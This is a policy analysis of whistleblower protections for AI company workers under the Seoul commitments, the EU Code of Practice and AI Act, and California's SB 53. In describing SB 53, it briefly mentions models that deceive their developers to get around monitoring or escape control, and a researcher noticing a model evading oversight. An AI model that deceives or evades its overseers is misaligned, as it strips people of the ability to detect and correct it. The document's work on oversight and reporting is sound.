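### Anthropic's provision of September 2023

The drafters could have found a precedent for a reporting channel without the Right to Warn letter. Eight months before Seoul, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stricter safeguards at each higher level. The last of its eight procedural commitments is to implement "a non-compliance reporting policy" that allows anonymous feedback and has "an appropriate reporting chain".

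The provision is only 27 words long, so lack of space does not convincingly explain why the Seoul text has nothing similar. The promise was modest, though. Anthropic had to keep it only "as part of reaching ASL-3", and classed its models at the time as ASL-2. The provision covered only breaches of the scaling policy, and it did not mention retaliation or specify who would receive reports. Another commitment required a Responsible Scaling Officer to report any deficiencies to the board every quarter, but the officer could report only those they heard about.

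The British government had good reason to know the policy. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, none of which was devoted to concerns raised by staff. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* covers all nine, starting with responsible scaling, and repeats answers from a letter of 5 October 2023.

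Specialists also overlooked the subject. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, March 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, concentrating on seven practices judged vital to reducing catastrophic risk. It recommended lower risk thresholds, earlier outside checks and a clear rule for alerting governments, but none of its recommendations mentioned employee reporting. The British list used for the comparison had no such item, so the researchers were less likely to notice the gap. This makes an innocent explanation fairly plausible: the 2023 documents on which the Seoul commitments built had left the subject out, and nobody added it.

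Reporting channels may also have been left out to secure more signatures. The then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Computer Weekly and other outlets that it was "a world first" for so many companies from so many places to agree to the same commitments, and each extra demand might have led a company to refuse. Some companies dislike the subject. The founder of AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, told Transformer that one of them had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He did not name the company, and it may not have been at Seoul. Without a record of the negotiations, outsiders cannot tell whether any company would have refused to sign because of a clause as mild as Anthropic's.

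## What the EU Code of Practice asks of signatories

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code of Practice) on 10 July 2025, nearly fourteen months after the Seoul summit. AI companies can sign the Code, which covers models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it mentions whistleblowers, internal reporting channels and retaliation.

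### A voluntary way to comply with a binding law

The Code supplements the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models, and the Code describes one way to do this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Other companies must show compliance by other means, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

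Signing the Code therefore has greater consequences than signing the Seoul commitments. A company that neglects either risks bad publicity, but one that neglects the Code after signing it also loses its easiest way of showing that it obeys the law. Even so, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

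The passages on whistleblowers are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text along with a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

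### Measure 8.3, item by item

Commitment 8 is the closest counterpart to paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments. Both cover the allocation of responsibilities and resources, but under Measure 8.3, signatories also "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure lists seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture.

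Three of them concern how a company makes decisions:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- The company allows staff to discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to do so without bias.

The tester whose company altered her results would have reason to care about all three. For example, her colleagues would have an incentive to understate the model's risks if their bonuses depended on releasing it on time.

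Two more indicators concern whether reporting works in practice. One is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of the channels for doing so and familiar with the safety framework. The other is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports appropriately. If a hotline receives no calls, a survey can help show whether nothing is wrong or nobody trusts it.

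Another indicator is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it online.

The last is that the company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and creating a hostile work environment. The wording covers "any person" who acquired the information through work for the company, not only employees. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information, but does not have to show that anyone broke the law. This partly addresses the employees' complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

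It is less clear whether this indicator covers a worker who goes to the press. It refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, and "publishing" suggests something more public than a confidential report to a regulator. But both verbs may apply only to disclosures to authorities, in which case the indicator would not cover disclosure to a newspaper. The indicator does not cover a tester who takes her concern only to the company's board, although punishing her would be hard to reconcile with letting staff challenge decisions.

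### Examples, not duties

The Code introduces the seven indicators as examples and joins them with "and/or", so none of them is a duty in itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise presents the regular notice about whistleblower policy as an example of how a company might foster a healthy risk culture.

Measure 8.3 could have made its list compulsory by introducing it with "will include". The Code's glossary defines "including", in all its grammatical forms, as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Measure 8.2 uses the word this way when it lists the resources for managing risk, which "will include" people, money, information and computing power.

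A signatory would therefore not automatically breach the Code by lacking an internal reporting channel or by punishing a worker for contacting the authorities, although the punishment might well breach other laws. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's rules for general-purpose models, would have to show that the company had failed to promote a healthy risk culture overall.

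The Code still asks for more than paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a company with none of the seven indicators would struggle to explain how it had promoted a healthy culture. Signatories must also keep track of their processes and decisions for managing systemic risk, so that they can show the AI Office on request how they follow the chapter. The Office could use these records to ask what happened to a particular report.

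It makes sense to treat some of the items as indicators, because a company can't control whether its staff say in an anonymous survey that they feel comfortable, or whether anyone uses its hotline. It can promise not to retaliate and to send its workers a policy once a year, since it controls both.

The Code is also firmer about reports from outsiders than about reports from staff, an imbalance it shares with the Seoul commitments. Under Measure 9.1, signatories "will" make it easier for users, other companies and third parties to report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Like the Seoul commitments, the Code treats staff as a security risk, since its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by "disgruntled employees". Unlike them, it also recognises, at least through examples, that staff may have good reason to report their employer.

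### What the earlier drafts promised

A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) lists whistleblower protection among the measures in the Code's first draft, from November 2024. The next two drafts contained separate commitments on whistleblower protection, but the final version dropped those commitments.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, had the most detailed whistleblower provisions. Signatories with more than 50 employees would set up secure and confidential channels for written and spoken reports. An impartial person or department would acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers would be protected from all forms of retaliation. The draft also proposed six performance indicators, such as an anonymous way to raise concerns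 specifically about models with systemic risk, and records of how quickly the company responded. Companies would keep evidence of their whistleblower policies to show the AI Office on request.

By March 2025, a single sentence had replaced all this. Under Commitment II.13 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would promise not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers every year of the AI Office's mailbox for such information, if one existed. The draft also removed performance indicators from the whole Code, not just this part.

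| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting channel | Commitment, with deadlines, for companies with more than 50 employees | No separate commitment | Example of an indicator |
| No retaliation | Commitment to protect people covered by the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Commitment to protect any worker who informs authorities about systemic risks | Example of an indicator, covering any person who does so |
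| Information for workers | Commitment to explain internal and external reporting | Commitment to an annual notice of any AI Office mailbox | Example of an indicator, an annual notice of the company's own policy |

The final text restored some of what the March draft had dropped, namely the internal channels and staff surveys in Measure 8.3. It also described retaliation more fully. But it listed the promise not to retaliate, a commitment in both earlier drafts, only as an example.

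Removing the December draft's rules on reporting channels may matter less than it seems. Most of them restated what the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive already required, and the drafters said stakeholders had asked for this. Companies subject to the Directive still had to follow it after the rules were dropped.

The promise in the March draft is harder to replace. It was not tied to the Directive or limited to workers in Europe, so, read literally, it would have covered a tester in San Francisco who wrote to the AI Office about a dangerous model. EU law generally does not protect her from her employer, so an explicit commitment by the company would have helped her more than a reminder of rights she did not have.

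The chairs' statement does not explain why this promise is no longer a commitment, though it refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One possible reason is that the final Code exists to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, while whistleblower protection comes under Article 87. That would justify leaving the Directive's rules to the Directive. It explains the change to the March promise less well, because a worker's report to the AI Office could help reveal a breach of Article 55.

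### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

Workers in Europe are protected mainly by Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive, and the national laws that implement it, rather than by the Code. Under the Code's recital (d), one of the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, Measure 8.3 does not affect any duty under those laws. A company that must have a reporting channel under the Directive must therefore still have one, even though the Code mentions channels only as an example.

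Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive applies to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

In a guide on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, Santeri Koivula and Karl Koch explain what this means for workers. Koivula was a fellow at the institute and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so they write as supporters of whistleblowing, but they are frank about the gaps in the law.

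Workers may report any suspected violation of the AI Act, including attempts to get around it. The guide gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55. The tester could probably make a similar report, since a company that recorded a dangerous model as safe may have breached its duty to assess systemic risk. She would need reasonable grounds for her belief but would stay protected even if investigators found no violation.

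It is uncertain whether the law covers risks that arise only from internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model inside its own organisation. This could matter a great deal to a worker worried about a model that her company uses for research but has not released.

The Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former workers who learned of a breach through their work. It also protects people who help them, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship.

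A worker can report internally, to a national authority, or to both, and does not have to wait for the company to finish before contacting the authority. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, with the same seven-day and three-month deadlines as the December draft. National authorities normally have three months to respond, or up to six in complex cases.

A whistleblower can go public if an earlier report did not lead to an adequate response in time. She can also do so straight away if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger, or has grounds to expect retaliation or collusion if she reports to the authorities. She may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. These conditions settle some points that the Right to Warn letter left open, such as when other processes count as having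 failed. National versions of the law differ, though, and many allow public disclosure only as a last resort.

If the company dismisses a worker who made a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. This gives the worker a substantial advantage, because the employer usually holds the documents that would show why it dismissed her. If she wins, she can get her job back with full back pay.

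Explicit protection for reports about the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch explain that before then, a worker who reported a concern about AI might have been protected if the concern also fell under a subject the Directive covered, such as product safety or data protection.

Even after that date, a worker's protection may depend on her country. A directive takes effect through national laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some governments might be late in adding the AI Act to theirs. In 2024 the Commission found that several countries needed to protect whistleblowers better against retaliation and cover a wider range of breaches. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet designated a specialist recipient for AI disclosures when the guide appeared.

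### The AI Office's reporting tool

On the day the Commission published the Code, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs warned that "some legal gaps remain" and named whistleblower protection as an example. They recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI. They said the channel should allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for a response, options for going public and clear rules on trade secrets. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, was one of the chairs.

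The AI Office opened such a channel on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises, can submit a report and supporting documents in any EU language, anonymously if they wish. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are.

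The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes how the channel handles reports. Three designated staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on the outcome within three months, or six at most. It voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities, which no other EU-level channel had done.

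The initiative welcomed the tool as the first of its kind in the world. It disclosed that it had given the Office limited advice on the channel's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent. But it acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice and that the Office had yet to prove it could enforce the rules.

The tool provided the anonymity and deadlines the chairs had requested, but it opened eight months before the Directive's legal protection explicitly covered reports about the AI Act. The initiative argued that the Directive might already apply because the Act is a product safety law, but it still advised workers to see a lawyer first. During those months, anyone reporting only a breach of the AI Act could count on no safeguard except anonymity.

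Anonymity also has limits. If only three people knew the tester's original result, her company could guess who had reported it, no matter how secure the inbox was.

Workers outside the EU can use the tool, but using it does not give them the Directive's protection. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an employee in the United States might still qualify for protection through the SEC under a separate procedure. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected even workers in Europe to get the strongest protection by reporting to national authorities, which could pass cases on to the EU.

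The Office runs a separate service for complaints from outside the industry. This service requires complainants to identify themselves, and the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* directs insiders who want anonymity to the whistleblower tool.

### Signatories, fines and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted Measure 8.3 but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

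Nine of the twenty companies that eventually made the Seoul commitments have signed the Code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The Code therefore filled the gap in the Seoul commitments for fewer than half of the companies that made them. None of the Chinese, South Korean or Emirati companies has signed, though some may not offer models in the EU that fall under the chapter.

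Meta refused to sign the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page that follows the drafting process, so it has no commitment under Measure 8.3. But the AI Act still applies to any models it provides in the EU, and its workers there can still rely on the Directive. Meta's European workers have lost less from the refusal than they would have under the March draft, because the Code's items on whistleblowing are only examples.

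On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Directive began to cover reports about them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

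These powers make a report to the AI Office more useful, since the Office can check a worker's account against the company's documents and the model itself. They do less for a worker who loses her job, because the fines are for breaches of the Act's duties on providers, and she would seek reinstatement and back pay under the national law that implements the Directive.

A few days earlier, on 27 July, the Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force, amending the AI Act mainly to make it easier to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises its effects as later deadlines for many high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, none of which concerns whistleblower protection. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting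 date of 2 August 2026, so the delay for high-risk systems did not postpone the date on which whistleblowers were due to gain explicit protection.

The Omnibus may still affect reporting indirectly. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) notes that the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The whistleblower tool accepts reports about providers of systems within the Office's remit, so a worker whose company makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it should be able to report problems with either one there. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges delays in setting up the national governance of the AI Act, so a worker who prefers to report to an authority in her own country may find it less prepared than the AI Office.

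## What California law requires

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state's employment law matters a great deal to people who work on AI. State law protected some whistleblowers before the Seoul summit, and SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, added to that protection from January 2026. SB 53 also requires large AI developers to have an internal reporting channel, which the EU Code of Practice mentions only as an example.

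### What the Labor Code already protected

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to employers in every industry. It forbids any rule or policy that prevents an employee from disclosing a violation of a law or regulation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code*). The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a violation. She can take it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

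The section also bans retaliation for these reports, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 for state legislators. The analysis also describes a whistleblower hotline that the state's Attorney General must run under section 1102.7. The Attorney General's office refers calls to the appropriate authority and keeps the caller's identity confidential during its initial review.

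Under section 1102.5, OpenAI could not lawfully have stopped its Californian staff from reporting a crime to the police in May 2024, whatever its internal policies said. But the section gives little protection to an employee who sees a danger that breaks no law. CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act*, a notice to staff at a Californian state university, lists unsafe working conditions as well as legal violations, but that covers only risks to employees, not to the public.

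In the summer of 2024, the tester would have had to connect her altered result to some law, because her company's promises at Seoul were not a statute or regulation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature was already considering an AI safety bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, when the Right to Warn letter appeared. The bill would have let employees report noncompliance to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It would also have greatly expanded what they could report, by requiring developers to have safety protocols before training a model and barring them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A worker who thought a release posed such a risk could therefore have reported it as a violation.

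Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of the quoted objections concerned whistleblowers.

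He then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for comment in spring 2025.

The most detailed comments on its whistleblower section came from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Bullock and Arnold (2025) welcomed the section in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* but raised three problems.

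They read the draft as suggesting that a worker who reported a risk should be protected only if the company had violated its own policies. They thought this would backfire, because a company could reduce the number of protected reports by adopting weaker policies. They instead recommended a test from federal law, which protects a government employee who reasonably believes she is disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

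The draft had also overlooked section 1102.5, which already protected reports of lawbreaking in California. Bullock and Arnold argued that a new law for AI workers would therefore probably be redundant unless it also covered other reports, such as those about serious dangers that break no law.

Their last recommendation was a secure government hotline or office for disclosures about AI. They thought it would benefit companies as well as whistleblowers, since a careful recipient would be less likely to let trade secrets reach competitors. They thought it would also help the government act on reports, and warned that without a clear procedure, officials might receive a vital one and do nothing.

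By July 2025, the legislature was considering SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener, which proposed to protect AI employees who disclosed "critical risks". That month, after the expert group's final report, Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the bill would also require the largest companies to be open about their safety practices.

Legislators then narrowed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the changes to "opposition concerns" and lists them in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, six days after the last major amendments. The one that most directly affected whistleblowers was the removal of contractors from the protections. Other changes affected them indirectly:

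- The revenue at which a company counts as a large developer, and so must have an anonymous reporting channel, rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Some kinds of critical safety incident now had to cause actual harm.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, though the committee noted that some interest groups might not have had time to update their positions. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) attributed the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying, which fits the committee's explanation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

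### Who is bound and who is protected

SB 53's whistleblower provisions form a new chapter of the Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full Act.

The chapter applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much. The ban on retaliation covers all frontier developers, but only large ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must provide an anonymous internal channel.

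A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injury or death after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

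The tester fits this definition well, because her job is to assess such risks. A security engineer who guards the weights probably does too. A researcher who improves the model's abilities and notices it evading oversight is a less clear case, because she isn't responsible for managing that risk. The definition does not mention former employees, who wrote most of the Right to Warn letter.

### What a covered employee can report, and to whom

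A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act's rules on transparency and safety frameworks.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

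The phrase "specific and substantial danger" is almost the wording that Bullock and Arnold recommended. They proposed protecting warnings about any such danger to the public. The legislature also required that the danger result from a catastrophic risk, so this provision doesn't cover warnings about a model that might seriously injure 20 people.

The ground for reporting violations is broad because a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. These duties resemble the promises made at Seoul, but California law now makes them binding. If the tester's company altered her result to avoid a safeguard that its framework required, she could report a violation without showing that the model was likely to kill anyone.

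This brings back a milder form of the problem Bullock and Arnold identified in the draft report. A company that writes a stricter framework gives its staff more violations to report and could be fined for more failures. But the company must have a framework, and a covered employee can still report a catastrophic danger that the framework doesn't address.

The employee can take either kind of report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can use the Attorney General's existing hotline, so California met the request for a government hotline without creating one specifically for AI. The list of recipients does not include journalists, the public, or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 would still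 protect an employee who reported a violation of the law to that office.

The Act gives some protection to confidential information once it reaches the state. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Before officials send a report to the legislature, the governor or another government body, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These rules address much of the concern about leaks that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised in 2024.

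### Gag clauses, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Because the ban includes enforcement, it also covers contracts that employees signed before the Act. Another clause prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures protected under section 1102.5.

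These rules are narrower than the first principle of the Right to Warn letter. They do not ban non-disparagement agreements outright, so a company could still ask a departing employee not to criticise it in the press, but could not use the agreement to keep her from going to the Attorney General.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either keep a notice on display at every workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

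Section 1107.1(e) is the provision closest to what the Seoul commitments lacked. It requires a large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It therefore needs a way to write back to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as the secure inbox that the EU's AI Office uses.

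At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. So if the tester accused the chief safety officer of altering her results, the company would not have to show him the report, but the Act doesn't expressly forbid showing it to him. The Act also doesn't specify who should run the channel, which could be a problem if she accuses a manager who handles the reports.

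To use the anonymous channel, an employee only has to believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or violation. To be protected from retaliation, she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is a harder test to meet. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore have a right to report anonymously but little protection if the company worked out who she was.

SB 53 requires a company's safety framework to describe its "internal governance practices", a phrase about as general as paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments. The legislature evidently did not think this was enough, since it required a reporting channel separately. This counts against the argument that the Seoul drafters had no need to mention reporting channels because any system of internal accountability would include one.

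### Going to court

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her, though it does not have to be the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

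The burden of proof could decide a case like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI cited a leak as the reason for firing him, but he said his security memo to the board was part of the reason. If a court accepted that such a memo was a protected report and contributed to a dismissal, the employer would have to prove that it would have dismissed the employee for the leak alone.

EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer sooner, but California's standard of proof for the employer is demanding.

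The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also order temporary relief while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. When deciding whether to grant that relief, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order. Temporary relief matters because a lawsuit can take years, and colleagues may decide long before it ends that reporting is too risky.

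The Act is weaker on public penalties. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties do not cover retaliation or the lack of an anonymous channel. A company that wrote a reporting channel into its framework and then failed to provide it might still face a fine, while a company that left the channel out would not, which is a slightly perverse result. Remedies and penalties under other laws remain available in both cases.

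### The dispute over eligibility

Three months after Newsom signed the Act, the San Francisco Public Press published its main criticism of the whistleblower provisions, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Winshell reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Removing contractors from the Act's protections is hard to defend on safety grounds. The Act treats outside evaluators as important, since it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the tester worked for one of those evaluators, she could run the same tests on the same model and find the same altered result, but SB 53 would not protect her from losing the contract.

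Limiting protection to staff who work on risk causes a different problem. An employee who works on something else may notice a danger in a launch meeting or a conversation between engineers, and she may have no lawyer to tell her whether she counts as "responsible" for a risk.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticised the high threshold for safety disclosures and preferred the broader test in proposed federal legislation.

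The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis for the state Senate, names the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. It describes the result as "enhanced whistleblower protections for employees reporting AI safety violations". In his statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener presented the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel as part of a law that would make AI safer without holding back innovation. He did not explain why only some employees should qualify.

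The best reply to the critics is section 1107.1(j) of the Act, which preserves the rights of employees who are not covered employees to report violations under section 1102.5, an older law. Because SB 53 turned many safety promises into legal duties, it gave every employee of a frontier developer in California more violations to report. A product manager who learns that her company has ignored its safety framework can report it with protection under the older law, even though she isn't a covered employee.

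| | Violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Lesser danger to the public that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Neither |
| Other employee | Section 1102.5 | Neither | Neither |
| Contractor | Neither | Neither | Neither |

"Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the protection given to covered employees, or to any employee who reports a violation, but it is fair for contractors and for employees outside the safety teams who see a serious danger that no rule forbids. The central complaint of the Right to Warn letter was that employees lacked protection for reporting such dangers, and SB 53 added it only for those whose job is to manage the risk.

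### What the computing threshold leaves out

The scheme depends on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. An operation is an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

SB 1047 used the same number, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so his objection also applies to the threshold in the law he signed a year later.

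That objection became stronger in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. The next day, backslashN (2026) reported in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's figure included reinforcement learning, so it seems to be counted in much the same way as the figure in the Act.

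Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because the whistleblowing duties apply to the company, and one model above the threshold is enough to make it a frontier developer. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement about "most" models was consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

The whistleblower chapter also refers to dangers from a "foundation model", a broad term that covers general-purpose models and sets no minimum amount of computing. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

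SB 53's duties to publish a framework, assess risks and report incidents apply only to frontier models, those above the threshold. If the tester's model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, it would fall below the threshold, and her company could probably alter her result without violating SB 53. With no violation to report, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that there was a catastrophic danger to be protected under the Act. The product manager, who could rely only on section 1102.5, would have no violation of SB 53 to report.

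A company that has never trained a model above the threshold, and does not intend to, has no duties under the whistleblower chapter. As training methods improve, such a company could build a model as capable as those that worried the legislature in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the computing power needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm might fall. The EU's AI Act uses a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so it would cover some models that California's law misses.

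Workers may also struggle to tell whether the law covers their employer. If outside experts overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used, an employee on one team at a more secretive company could easily misjudge her own company's use. She might report the company and only then learn that it was not a frontier developer.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account how easily outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. It adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a poorly chosen threshold could spread.

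### Use since January 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no known lawsuit, court ruling or penalty under the new whistleblower chapter, apart from a 2026 subpoena from the California Attorney General related to the dismissals at OpenAI. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

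The lack of public cases is weak evidence that employees are not using the law, because reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests and reports made through a company's anonymous channel may never leave the company. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The annual report will not include concerns employees raised only inside their companies.

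## Which warnings are protected, and who may receive them

The disagreement in this debate is about dangers that break no law. People differ on how serious such a danger must be before a worker can safely report it, and on whom she may tell. Hardly anyone thinks a company should be free to punish a worker for reporting a crime to the authorities.

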